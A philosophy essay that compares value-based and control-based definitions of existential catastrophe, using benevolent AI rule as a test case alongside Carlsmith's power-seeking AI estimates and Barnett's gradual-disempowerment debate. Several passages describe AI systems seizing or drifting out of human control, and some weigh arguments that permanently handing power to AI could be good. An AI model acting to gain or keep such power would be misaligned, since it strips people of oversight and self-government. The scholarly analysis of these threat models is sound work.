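Two more versions would be worth adding. The first would start after 300 years of AI rule, to test for status quo bias. The second would replace the AI systems with an equally kind and permanent human dynasty. A control-based definition counts the dynasty's rule as human control, while Sparrow's argument implies that its subjects are unfree too. If participants judged the dynasty and the AI systems alike, that would suggest that they object to having any master, human or not.

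Even clear results about what people value wouldn't establish what is valuable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about the experience machine. The fact that most people care about something doesn't entail that it matters, although the best explanation of why they care may be that it does. That explanation is stronger when bias and misunderstanding can't account for people's answers, and the experiment could help rule those out.

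### How much weight the verdicts can bear

Most of the errors in the experience machine studies would here push people towards judging benevolent AI rule a catastrophe. Readers who distrust the rulers, dislike risk or prefer the present arrangement will judge it too harshly. Some attachment to control would probably remain after correcting for these errors, since most of Bartling and colleagues' subjects valued decision rights for their own sake. This is fair evidence that self-government has some value apart from its results, but hardly evidence that it makes up more than 44% of the future's value, the share at which its loss would pass the 50% threshold in the earlier illustration. It gives even less support to the control-based claim that losing control is a catastrophe however little self-government is worth.

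The judgement that benevolent AI rule is not a catastrophe has a different weakness. Schubert and colleagues found that people pay most attention to death and suffering, and nobody dies or suffers when kind AI systems take over. Without prompting, most of the public in these samples didn't share Parfit's judgement about extinction. Someone who overlooks all future generations when judging extinction can easily overlook that, under AI rule, those generations will never govern themselves. So if a survey found that most people see no catastrophe in benevolent AI rule, it would give little support to a value-based definition.

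Using more familiar cases, such as slaves with gentle masters, doesn't remove the problem. Doubts about AI rulers' kindness may contribute to our unease about them, but the danger that a gentle master turns cruel may contribute even more to our horror at the slaves' situation.

A judgement about benevolent AI rule can therefore reasonably change someone's estimate of the value of self-government modestly. It is too uncertain to overturn a definition that does well in other respects.

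## Definitions as tools for setting priorities

Researchers and funders tend to prioritize the dangers they call existential catastrophes. We could therefore judge a definition of the term by whether the people who use it make better decisions than they would with a different one.

This standard has considerable merit, because usefulness seems easier to agree about than benevolent AI rule. The welfarist and the believer in non-domination reached different stable positions after reflection, and their judgements about such rule may partly reflect distrust of rulers or attachment to the present. If people would work to prevent engineered pandemics and hostile AI takeovers under either definition, then both definitions serve their purpose there, and a strange verdict on a case that nobody has to decide does no harm and is not a good reason to reject either one.

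### Carnap's four criteria

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed a general method for choosing definitions by their use. He called it *explication*, which means replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one for some purpose. *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (Brun 2015) discusses Carnap's example of fish. The everyday concept once clearly included whales. Biologists replaced it with a concept Carnap calls *piscis*, which covers, roughly, cold-blooded animals that have backbones and live in water. This excludes whales, but biologists can make more true generalizations about pisces than about everything people used to call fish. People with other purposes, such as fishmongers, can keep using the old concept. On Weatherson's theory of meaning, people who called whales fish were mistaken, but on Carnap's account they needn't have been, because biologists swapped one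 concept for another that suited their work better.

Carnap gave four criteria for a good replacement:

- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter.
- *Exactness*: explicit rules settle whether the concept applies, in as many cases as possible.
- *Fruitfulness*: the concept appears in many general statements, such as scientific laws.
- *Simplicity*: the definition is simple, and so are the laws that use it.

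All four criteria are matters of degree, and strength on one can make up for weakness on another. Carnap thought simplicity mattered least and used it mainly to choose between definitions that were otherwise about equally good. Brun adds that nobody has exact rules for balancing the criteria, so a term can have several adequate definitions.

How similar the new concept has to be to the old one depends on what people want it for. Botanists define "berry" in a way that excludes strawberries and blackberries but includes bananas and aubergines. This definition works well in botany, but a cook would say that it describes something other than berries.

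The two definitions of existential catastrophe compare as follows:

| Criterion | Value-based definition | Control-based definition |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Covers the standard examples, including permanent human dictatorships | Covers extinction and hostile AI takeovers, but not dictatorships or ruinous choices that humans make themselves |
| Exactness | States a precise condition, but applying it takes a theory of value, probabilities and a threshold | Needs fewer estimates, but there are several kinds and degrees of control |
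| Fruitfulness | Supports general advice about priorities among very different dangers | Supports general claims about how people lose power and why they can't regain it |
| Simplicity | One short condition | One short condition, or a list if it has extra clauses for the missing cases |

The value-based definition does better on similarity. It is harder to say which definition is more exact or more fruitful, because that depends on how the concept will be used. Someone dividing a budget between pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI needs to compare very different losses, while someone designing safeguards for AI may get more from a condition they can check without first settling what makes a future good. Carnap's later writings also make the criteria depend on purpose.

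None of the criteria requires a definition to match every judgment people make. Carnap accepted biologists' decision to stop classifying whales as fish, even though whales had been much clearer examples of fish than benevolent AI rule is of either a catastrophe or its absence.

Carnap also favored replacing words such as "warm" with quantities such as temperature, which allow finer distinctions and more general laws. Loss of expected value plays roughly the same role for existential catastrophe, and someone who could estimate every such loss accurately would rarely need the category. The category is useful when these losses are hard to estimate, or when the possible futures fall into clear groups anyway.

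Brun uses "explication" only for redesigning concepts to serve a theory. But he also says that being useful for practical problems can help make a theory good. Using Carnap's criteria to choose a concept for setting priorities therefore stretches the method a little, though probably not beyond what Carnap would have accepted.

### Loss of control as a marker

A supporter of a control-based definition can use this standard to explain why benevolent AI rule doesn't refute that definition. The explanation draws on Greaves's general point about evaluative and descriptive definitions. A purely descriptive definition, such as "the premature extinction of humanity", uses no evaluative words like "value" or "desirable". "The loss of a large fraction of the future's value" is therefore not purely descriptive.

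Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition of existential catastrophe might have advantages. For instance, some scientists avoid openly evaluative language and might discuss the subject more readily without it. Greaves isn't persuaded, and thinks it more natural to keep the concept evaluative, use it to identify which events deserve study, and have scientists analyze those events separately in descriptive terms.

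Greaves does see a use for more descriptive wording. We can start from an evaluative definition and replace or supplement its evaluative words with a description that we believe picks out the important actual cases. This usually narrows the definition, leaving out some possible sources of disvalue and drawing attention to those that seem to matter most in our situation. Her main example is the requirement that the loss be permanent, and she mentions that someone could also require the catastrophe to come from, say, badly managed new technology. She doesn't discuss loss of control, but her account fits it well. Someone who thinks that nearly every realistic way of permanently losing control would ruin the future could use "permanent loss of human control" as a marker for "great loss of value".

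Laws often use markers like this. Many countries let people vote from the age of 18, because age is a rough sign of the maturity that voting requires. The rule is reasonable even though some 16-year-olds are mature enough and some 40-year-olds aren't, because officials can check a date of birth much more easily than maturity, and with less room for abuse. Similarly, people might find it easier to agree on whether humans had lost control than on how much the future was worth.

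Greaves points out that anyone who makes such a substitution relies on their own evaluative and empirical beliefs, and that other people may think the marker matches its target less closely. In the earlier illustration, kind AI rule preserves 90% of the future's value and cruel AI rule preserves none. On those figures, someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that AI rulers would be cruel expects a permanent takeover to destroy 91% of the future's value. That is a catastrophe even if the threshold is 90%, so the marker works well for them. Someone who puts the chance of cruelty at 30% expects a loss of 37%, which is below even a 50% threshold, so by their own estimate the marker picks out the wrong events.

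Benevolent AI rule is a harmless counterexample only while it remains improbable. If researchers learned to build AI systems that would reliably rule well, loss of control would no longer indicate a great loss of value, and people who had chosen it only as a marker of such a loss would have a reason to drop it.

Some supporters of control-based definitions will reject this defense. On Greaves's account, the definition includes control because losing it usually leads to other bad outcomes. Sparrow objects to having a master even when the master is kind, so he would not accept that loss of control matters only as a sign of other losses. The defense supports the definition he wants, but not his reason for wanting it.

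### Maxipok and Beckstead's objection

Bostrom intended the concept of existential catastrophe to help set priorities. In his 2013 paper, he argued that such a catastrophe would destroy so much expected value that preventing one should be a dominant consideration whenever we act from an impersonal concern for humankind. He proposed a rule of thumb, Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe.

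Maxipok is useful because it simplifies a very hard problem. People who follow it only have to divide futures into those with an existential catastrophe and those without one, and make the first group less likely. They don't have to compare the many good ways the future might go. But the rule leaves out every difference within each group, so it is a good guide only if those differences are small or people can't do much about them.

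In *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, Beckstead (2013) uses the term *trajectory change* for a lasting change in how the world develops. An existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, but there are milder ones, and Beckstead argues that people may be able to do a lot about them. For example, the US Constitution could easily have been a different document, but it is hard to alter now that it exists. If today's norms and institutions can affect the far future in such ways, improving them might do more good than reducing existential risk.

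Beckstead grants that preventing extinction would be better than making the future a millionth better. But the best use of the next hour or dollar depends on how much people can achieve and how much effort others are already making, as well as on the size of the problem. He proposes replacing the focus on existential risk with the broader aim of making the lasting and changeable features of the far future go as well as possible. He thinks this aim is strictly more plausible, though less focused.

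In an emailed reply that Beckstead published, Bostrom says one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it becomes something like "do what is best" and has achieved "perfect sterility". Nobody could find a counterexample to that principle, but it wouldn't help anyone choose a project. This is a good argument for judging Maxipok by its usefulness, and it applies equally to definitions. Defining existential catastrophe as "whatever we should try hardest to prevent" would classify benevolent AI rule correctly, but it wouldn't help anyone decide how hard to work on preventing it.

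Bostrom also says that the concept is more useful the more sharply likely futures divide into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously and many degrees of goodness are about equally plausible. In the second case, he says, people would have to do a more complicated calculation. He gives some reasons to expect a sharp division: extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might approach the best path over time. But he accepts that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and the value of the long-term outcome might vary with them.

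### When reducing risk makes the future worse

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, set out that more complicated calculation. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which someone simply wastes the time or money. P<sub>x</sub> is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if they do *x*, and K<sub>x</sub> is the expected value of the future if they do *x* and no such catastrophe happens. P<sub>b</sub> and K<sub>b</sub> are the same quantities for the baseline. If we count a future with an existential catastrophe as worth 0, the action's overall impact is

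(P<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>)K<sub>b</sub> + P<sub>x</sub>(K<sub>x</sub> − K<sub>b</sub>)

The left-hand term is the action's *existential impact*, the good it does by making catastrophe less likely. The right-hand term is its *trajectory impact*, the good it does by improving the futures in which catastrophe doesn't happen. Multiplying out the brackets gives P<sub>x</sub>K<sub>x</sub> − P<sub>b</sub>K<sub>b</sub>, which is the expected value with the action minus the expected value without it.

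In the main example, *Strong World Government*, small terrorist groups could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments unite into a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%. But the new government permanently reduces cultural and moral diversity and increases authoritarian control, which lowers the value of civilization by 5% at all future times.

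Suppose the future is worth 100 if there is no catastrophe and no world government, and that forming the government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but lower the future's value to 95. Ignoring all other risks, the existential impact of forming it is (1 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. The net loss is 4, but under Maxipok the government should still be formed, because it makes extinction less likely and a 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe. The government would be worth forming only if it removed an extinction risk of more than 5%.

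A control-based definition wouldn't change Maxipok's recommendation, because humans run the world government and so keep control in the relevant sense. Someone who adopted this definition because they cared deeply about freedom could still get bad advice about an authoritarian state.

The choice of definition affects how the formula counts benevolent AI rule. Under a value-based definition, and with the earlier figures, it belongs among the futures without a catastrophe, and the 10 points it loses appear as a trajectory impact. Under a control-based definition it is a catastrophe, so the formula gives it a value of 0 and records a loss of 100. We could fix this by adding a term for the value that remains after a catastrophe. The overall impact would then be the same under both definitions, because it would depend on the estimates of value rather than on the definition.

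### Whether futures fall into two groups

Maxipok would still be a good rule if cases like *Strong World Government* were very rare. MacAskill and Assadi say this would follow from an assumption they call *Dichotomy*, together with other fairly harmless assumptions. Dichotomy holds that the possible values of the future form two tight clusters, one near zero and one very high, and that nothing we do can produce an outcome between them. If so, the only important thing we can do is make the high cluster more likely.

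Dichotomy would also remove the need for an exact threshold in value-based definitions. Greaves leaves open whether an existential catastrophe must destroy 50% or 90% of the future's value. If every possible outcome destroyed either almost none or almost all of that value, both thresholds would classify every outcome the same way. But if many outcomes lie in between, their classification depends on the threshold, so the definition is less exact than it looks.

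MacAskill and Assadi examine several arguments for Dichotomy, including the argument that any society above some moral threshold will eventually converge on a near-best form. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as not to be persuaded. The dictator's society could have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted. The same seems true of permanent AI rulers, who could devote any share of the galaxies to worthwhile ends.

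Another argument is that value has a fairly low upper limit. A future with a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people at any one time might be close to the best possible. Most of us wouldn't give up a guarantee of that future for a 0.1% chance of something even better and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. MacAskill and Assadi find a limit on goodness intuitive, but they don't think badness has one, because a future full of suffering could always be larger and so worse. Some bad futures would then be enormously worse than others, so people could do a great deal of good by making a terrible future less terrible.

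The best uses of resources might also be thousands of times better than nearly all others. Any future that didn't aim at them would then be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they think it wouldn't establish Dichotomy even if it were true. Different groups might control different parts of space, and only some of them might aim at the best uses. The future could then have anything from about 0% to 100% of its possible value, depending on how much of space those groups controlled.

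This last objection seems the strongest, because it doesn't require a view about how good the best futures are. It still depends on the division lasting, which MacAskill and Assadi argue is possible because the distances between stars may make a star system easy to defend. They also think AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying themselves and checking the copies against the originals. They consider lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction.

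They recommend that people who care about the long term work on *grand challenges*, events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. This threshold is hundreds of times lower than the ones Greaves suggests for existential catastrophe. Ann, who thinks self-government makes up 5% of the future's value, and Ben, who thinks it makes up 60%, would both call a permanent handover to kind AI systems a grand challenge, though they would disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. They would still disagree about how much priority it deserves, but the new term would hide that disagreement less because it covers problems of such different sizes.

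### Judging a rule of thumb

"Maxipok is false" may be the wrong kind of criticism to make of a rule of thumb. Cotton-Barratt calls it a "type error" in his reply to an EA Forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). He argues that no heuristic gives the right answer every time, so we should ask how often Maxipok gives good answers, especially compared with other heuristics that people might reasonably have adopted.

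MacAskill and Assadi replace Bostrom's rule of thumb with the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its existential impact. For example, an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that the paper is open about this substitution, but he isn't sure he would have accepted the precise claim even when he generally believed in Maxipok. To discard Maxipok, he would want practical guidelines for finding better actions as well as a proof that such actions exist.

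He also finds a weaker form of Dichotomy more plausible. He suggests that most lock-ins that predictably move us away from the best outcomes leave a future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, and so are existential catastrophes. He allows for exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between a civilization that uses its half well and one that doesn't. Maxipok could then guide many decisions well despite the exceptions.

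The reply is convincing but incomplete. MacAskill and Assadi suggest actions such as delaying the settlement of space and adding clauses that force governments to renew major treaties. They don't show that pursuing these aims would do more good than following Maxipok. A broad aim can be correct and still lead people to spread their efforts over projects whose effects nobody can predict.

But *Strong World Government* is one of many cases in which a rule that accepts any non-catastrophic loss of freedom in return for any reduction in extinction risk could go wrong, because governments often have to choose between security and freedom. Benevolent AI rule, by contrast, combines permanent power with reliable kindness. If that combination is as rare as most people expect, the rule "keep humans in control" will seldom go wrong because of it.

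It is also hard to find out how often either rule gives good answers. We can't check a thousand decisions about humanity's long-term future the way a chess player can test a rule of thumb over a thousand games, so we have to estimate the results from models and arguments. Unlike chess players, who agree about what counts as winning, we also disagree about which long-term outcomes would be good.

### Whose good decisions?

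We can't tell whether a definition leads to good decisions without some view about which decisions are good. Suppose Ann and Ben test the two definitions on the same list of projects. One project makes it more likely that AI systems would rule kindly if they took power, but also slightly more likely that they take it. Ann may count funding this project as a success, because she cares mostly about how well people live. Ben may count it as a failure, because he gives much more weight to self-government. Each finds that their own definition produces better decisions, so they still have the disagreement that the test was supposed to avoid.

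Ann and Ben could judge the definitions only by aims they share, such as preventing extinction and mass suffering, but this would favor Ann because it leaves out self-government. If they add self-government, they have to decide how much weight to give it, which was their original disagreement. Asking what the concept is for doesn't avoid the disagreement either. Huang (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering, Folk Commitments, and Reflective Equilibrium*, says that philosophers who revise a concept often appeal to its function to show that they haven't changed the subject. But Ann could say that the function of "existential catastrophe" is to mark the greatest losses of value, and Ben could say that it is to mark the points at which people lose the power to choose their future.

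*Re-engineering contested concepts* (Brun, 2022) describes similar disputes about justice, freedom and democracy. For example, someone who says North Korea isn't a democracy may be proposing that people shouldn't use "democracy" in a sense that includes it. Brun argues that theorists often make such proposals when they seem to be describing a concept, so defining a contested concept is partly normative. Theorists with rival definitions can avoid talking past each other if they start from the same ordinary usage and some of the same commitments. Ann and Ben share such a starting point, because they agree about extinction, hostile takeovers and many other cases. On this view, they really disagree about which concept people should adopt, even if neither is mistaken about what the words already mean.

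Usefulness can still settle some questions. Ann and Ben can both reject the most literal reading of "potential", for example, because anyone who relied on it would ignore some dictatorships that both of them want to prevent. They can also agree that a definition nobody knows how to apply is a bad tool. Their values matter when the definitions lead to different actions and the better action depends on how much self-government is worth.

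### Explication by reflective equilibrium

Brun (2017), in *Conceptual re-engineering*, argues that explication and reflective equilibrium belong to a single method. If he is right, usefulness and fit with considered judgements need not be rivals, although they have looked like rivals so far. The history supports his view. Goodman presented the mutual adjustment of rules and inferences as an example of how people define any term that already has an established use. He also referred readers to his own earlier theory of definition, which he had developed in response to Carnap.

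Brun thinks Carnap and Goodman each supply something the other lacks. Carnap describes explication as a one-way process of clarifying the old concept and then introducing the new one. In practice, trying to introduce the new concept often reveals an ambiguity that the clarification missed, or shows that no definition can meet all the criteria at once. Goodman's mutual adjustment allows for this, because people can go back and revise either their principles or their judgements. But Goodman says little about what makes the result good, apart from agreement between the two. Brun therefore adds two requirements from Carnap. The result must adequately respect the judgements people started with, so that they don't simply change the subject, and it must have theoretical virtues such as fruitfulness and simplicity.

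Suppose someone applying this method replaces a control-based definition with a value-based one, and finds that benevolent AI rule no longer counts as a catastrophe. They can then look for a better definition, give self-government more weight, or accept the new verdict, as biologists accepted that whales aren't fish. The best choice depends partly on how firmly they held the old verdict and partly on how useful the new definition is to them.

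The two standards then work as considerations within one method, though they can still conflict. Brun says that similarity and theoretical usefulness typically conflict, and he regards this tension as central to redesigning concepts. In the model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun, faithfulness to the starting commitments similarly competes with systematicity. The model has no measure of practical usefulness. Someone could add one, but they would have to decide how much weight to give it relative to the other measures, and how to score decisions about which Ann and Ben disagree.

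Ann and Ben can also adjust their value judgements about what is worth protecting. But usefulness should affect these judgements differently from judgements about how to apply a term. Ben might stop calling benevolent AI rule an existential catastrophe because he finds the term more useful without that case. That would give him no reason to stop believing that the loss of self-government is terrible, since a belief can be true even if it is inconvenient for setting priorities.

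## Whether agreement on realistic cases is enough

Ann and Ben may want to fund the same work despite their different definitions, since both want to prevent engineered pandemics, nuclear war and takeovers by hostile AI systems. The argument for leaving their disagreement alone runs:

1. Value-based and control-based definitions agree about every likely case.
2. Priorities depend only on likely cases.
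3. So the disagreement makes no difference to priorities, and people who set them can ignore it.

To be fair to the argument, suppose Ben's definition has an extra clause covering human dictatorships and other futures that humans ruin for themselves. Benevolent AI rule is then the main case still in dispute.

### Agreeing on what to do without agreeing why

People often act together for different reasons. Three judges may all find for the same tenant, one because of the wording of the lease, another because of an earlier ruling and another because eviction would be cruel. They can decide the case without first settling what makes a legal decision correct. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about such *incompletely theorized agreements* in 1995.

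Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to a split in AI policy between people who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased algorithms, and people who worry about far more capable systems. They recommend setting a theoretical disagreement aside when nobody is likely to resolve it soon and both sides face an urgent practical problem. They say that agreements of this kind made the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

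The disagreement about benevolent AI rule looks hard to resolve, since careful reflection may not end it. The urgency of the practical problem depends on how soon AI systems could take control, and Stix and Maas acknowledge that people may dispute such judgements too.

They also think that a divided field loses influence. Their example is a public quarrel in 2003 between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, which gave people a crude picture of nanotechnology as a field split in two. By contrast, the scientists who opposed missile defenses in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a few concrete policy goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Two cases can't show that unity made the difference, but officials plausibly prefer one proposal to two.

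Stix and Maas suggest, among other policies, protecting citizens' political autonomy from hidden systems that shape what they see and think. Some people would support this because of surveillance today, and others because they fear that one generation could lock in its values forever. Ann and Ben could also both support it. Ann might worry that manipulated people will choose a bad future, while Ben might say that manipulated people don't really govern themselves.

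### What the definition does to one estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives one probability that AI systems will disempower humanity and another that this would be an existential catastrophe, so we can see how much the choice of definition changes his result.

The report, which he released in 2021, gives a probability for each of six claims about the world by 2070, assuming each time that the earlier claims are true:

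| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build, and afford, powerful AI systems that plan and understand strategy | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% |
| Some systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
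| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's first five figures gives 5.4%, and including the last one gives 5.1%. The last claim is certain under a control-based definition like Ben's, so if Ann and Ben both accepted Carlsmith's figures, Ann would put the risk at 5.1% and Ben at 5.4%. That gap is much smaller than Carlsmith's uncertainty. When he tried low and high figures for the six claims, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

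The 95% doesn't cover most versions of benevolent AI rule, so it gives less support for ignoring the disagreement than it seems to. It applies only to cases where faults in AI systems' objectives led them to take power in ways nobody intended. Carlsmith says that sharing power with AI systems may be the right path for humanity if people choose it deliberately and understand what they are doing. His argument therefore doesn't cover a voluntary handover to well-designed systems. Cases where a faulty system took power and then ruled kindly presumably make up some of the remaining 5%.

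The 95% is also uncertain. Carlsmith says he hadn't thought about it very much. Ten reviewers of his report gave their own figures for this claim. Nine were between 50% and 98%, and the tenth was below 0.1%, perhaps because the reviewer misread the question. The reviewer who said 50% thought that the AI systems' values would probably be only subtly wrong, and might even be better than human values. Another, who said 80%, thought that in some of these scenarios humans should have given the systems power but hadn't.

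Superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting events, were even more doubtful. In 2022, 21 of them reviewed the report separately, and their median for this claim was 76.5%. After they and others had discussed the questions, the median in May 2023 was 40%. Using 40% in Carlsmith's calculation, with his other figures unchanged, lowers Ann's estimate to 2.2% and leaves Ben's at 5.4%. I wouldn't rely heavily on the 40%, because a question that rests on five earlier assumptions is easy to misread, and the separate answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. But it suggests that the definitions may disagree about many takeovers by misaligned AI, as well as about rule by benevolent AI.

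Some of that disagreement is unrelated to how AI systems treat people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) lists several reasons someone might deny that disempowerment would be catastrophic. They might think that creating happy people doesn't make the world better, that our descendants might suffer, or that whatever replaces us might be wiser and more numerous. Someone who holds one of these views and uses a value-based definition could disagree with Ben even about a takeover that ended in extinction. So how often the definitions agree depends on people's ethics as well as their forecasts.

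We still have good reason to expect loss of control and loss of value to go together. Bales points out that people who care whether humanity survives make many of today's important decisions, and that disenfranchising humanity would remove this safeguard. But he is discussing AI systems that don't care about human flourishing, so it is unsurprising that losing control to them goes badly.

### When an unlikely case changes the ranking

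Suppose that benevolent AI rule really is unlikely. It could still affect which projects Ann and Ben should fund.

Ann and Ben can agree about all the probabilities, and about how bad a hostile AI takeover would be, and still choose different projects. Suppose they can pay for only one of two. Project 1 cuts the chance of a hostile takeover by 1.0 percentage point. Project 2 cuts it by 0.7 points and also cuts the chance of benevolent AI rule by 0.5 points, perhaps by persuading governments never to give AI systems irrevocable powers. Ann counts only hostile takeovers, so she prefers Project 1, by 1.0 to 0.7. Ben counts every permanent loss of control, including benevolent AI rule, so he adds the two reductions and prefers Project 2, by 1.2 to 1.0.

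Whether Ann and Ben choose differently depends on how much the projects change the chance of benevolent AI rule, compared with how much the projects differ on the cases that Ann and Ben agree about. We don't need to know how likely benevolent AI rule is. If its probability was only 0.5%, Project 2 would eliminate it and Ben's total would still be 1.2. If its probability was 20% and neither project affected it, Ann and Ben would both choose Project 1. The projects differ by 0.3 points on hostile takeovers, so Ben switches to Project 2 once it cuts the chance of benevolent AI rule by more than 0.3 points.

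If benevolent AI rule has a probability of 0.1%, no project can reduce that probability by more than 0.1 percentage points, and Ben would have to choose Project 1 after all. But a project can also make an unlikely outcome much more likely. Suppose that Project 3 gives AI systems better values without making them any less likely to take over, so that the probability of hostile takeover falls by 2.0 percentage points and the probability of benevolent AI rule rises by the same amount.

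| Project | Change in hostile takeover | Change in benevolent AI rule | Fewer catastrophes, value-based | Fewer catastrophes, control-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | −2.0 | +2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

Project 3 is the best of the three by Ann's count but worthless by Ben's. This is awkward for Ben, who surely thinks a kind ruler is better than a murderous one.

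Some of the trouble comes from counting all catastrophes as equally bad, and we could instead weight them by how much of the future's value they destroy. If a hostile takeover destroys all of it and benevolent AI rule destroys a share *w*, the three projects are worth 1.0, 0.7 + 0.5*w* and 2.0(1 − *w*). Project 2 is then worth more than Project 1 only if *w* is above 60%.

Ann thinks self-government makes up 5% of the future's value, and Ben thinks it makes up 60%. In the earlier illustration, with a secure future, *w* was 14.5% for Ann and 64% for Ben. By Ann's weights, Project 3 is worth 1.71, Project 1 is worth 1.0 and Project 2 is worth about 0.77. By Ben's, Project 2 is worth 1.02, Project 1 is worth 1.0 and Project 3 is worth 0.72. They still rank the projects differently, but Ben's preference for Project 2 is now very slight and he no longer has to call Project 3 worthless.

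Weighing can also correct the choice of someone whose definition isn't in dispute. Suppose someone thinks self-government is worth 50% of the total, which makes *w* 55%. With a threshold of 50%, benevolent AI rule is an existential catastrophe under their value-based definition, so if they count catastrophes they choose Project 2 over Project 1. But by their own weights Project 2 is worth only 0.975, and they should have chosen Project 1.

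### Whether benevolent AI rule is unrealistic

Hardly anyone predicts the exact test case, in which rulers who cannot be removed use whole galaxies well. But some people expect a future where the definitions conflict in much the same way.

In April 2024, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett commented on Leonard Dung's paper *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, which concludes that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Barnett objected that "disempowerment" could mean two very different things. Humans might receive less than 1% of the world's income but live comfortably and be treated well, or they might live in permanent poverty and oppression. Barnett thinks the comfortable future is acceptable and more or less what AI will bring by default, and that the oppressive one is much worse and less likely. Dung replied that he could have explained the term more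 clearly and that he mainly meant oppression or extinction. But his paper defines permanent disempowerment as any condition in which humanity can never again determine its own future, which may well include the comfortable future Barnett described.

In Barnett's comfortable future, AI systems own nearly everything and pursue their own goals, so it isn't quite benevolent AI rule. Its value depends largely on whether the AI systems' lives matter. If they have no experiences and no interests that count, almost all of the world's resources go to waste, and the outcome is probably a catastrophe under a value-based definition, as it is under a control-based one. If their lives do matter, most of the future's value might survive, in which case only the control-based definition counts the outcome as a catastrophe.

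Barnett thinks AI systems may well matter morally. In January 2025, he responded to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit 2025), a forum post. The post introduces a paper by Kulveit and colleagues that treats permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. Barnett compared humanity to the aristocracy during the industrial revolution. Aristocrats lost much of their relative power but didn't necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Humans could likewise lose influence peacefully while both they and AI systems benefit from trade.

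The comparison supports Barnett's argument less than it may seem to. Aristocrats could become industrialists, and the people who gained power over them had the same needs and lifespans as they did. The choice of aristocrats also matters, because after 1917 many in Russia lost their property as well as their influence, and some were killed.

Another commenter, Ian Turner, asked what humans would have to trade once machines did almost everything better. Barnett answered that they could still own land, businesses and investments, and live on these as retired people do. Turner doubted this would last, because if superintelligent AI systems earn better returns on capital than humans do, they should eventually own nearly all of it.

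Turner's point about shares is right, but it doesn't imply that humans become poor. Suppose that humans and AI systems each start with half the world's capital, and that after all spending, human capital grows by 5% a year and AI capital by 10%. After a century, humans own slightly less than 1% of the total, but they are about 130 times richer than when they started. This is close to Barnett's comfortable future. The weak point of that future is things that growth can't produce more of, such as land, because people with 1% of the world's wealth can't easily outbid the owners of the other 99%.

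A share of 1% is also worth something only if the law protects it. Barnett argues that each of us is already far weaker than the rest of society combined, but we don't live in fear, because laws protect us. Turner asked whether chimpanzees or dolphins could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitats. I think Turner's comparison fits AI better, because the people who could overpower any one of us mostly need the same laws for their own protection. AI systems might need laws to protect them from each other, but those laws wouldn't have to protect humans.

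Barnett has since said that he objects to AI systems taking power by force, and that a peaceful and voluntary transfer would probably be good or at least neutral. But his best guess about how AI could go wrong is still a peaceful transfer that ends badly, in which people retire and leave AI systems in charge, the systems' values drift over the years, and the systems eventually stop listening to humans. So even someone who welcomes a peaceful transfer can expect some to end in futures that count as existential catastrophes under both definitions.

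How an AI system gets power may be a clue to how it will use it. Thorstad says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law as well as money. He adds that very few people want to rule the world. An AI system that cared about people might also be unwilling to seize permanent power over them, although rulers have often seized power for what they said was the public good. If Thorstad is right, coups by kind AI systems should be rare, but his argument gives no reason to think that such systems would refuse power that people offered them. Benevolent AI rule is therefore more likely to begin with people deciding to hand over power than with a coup.

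### Decisions about the disputed case itself

Some people already recommend a handover of some kind to AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that aligned AI (AI with the goals people intended it to have) could do better on all three. It says that refusing to hand over control to such AI could be a grave mistake, and that the AI might even increase people's effective control over their situation. Ben could accept this argument for a handover that people can reverse, but not for a permanent one.

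Suppose humanity has tested some AI systems for decades and must now decide whether to give them permanent authority. If humans stay in charge, there is an 80% chance of a good future, worth 100, and a 20% chance of ruin, worth 0. If they hand over power, there is a 95% chance that the systems rule well, which is worth 90 if only welfare counts, and a 5% chance of ruin. The expected values are 80 and 85.5, so a strict welfarist should hand over power. But under Ben's definition, the handover raises the chance of an existential catastrophe from 20% to 100%.

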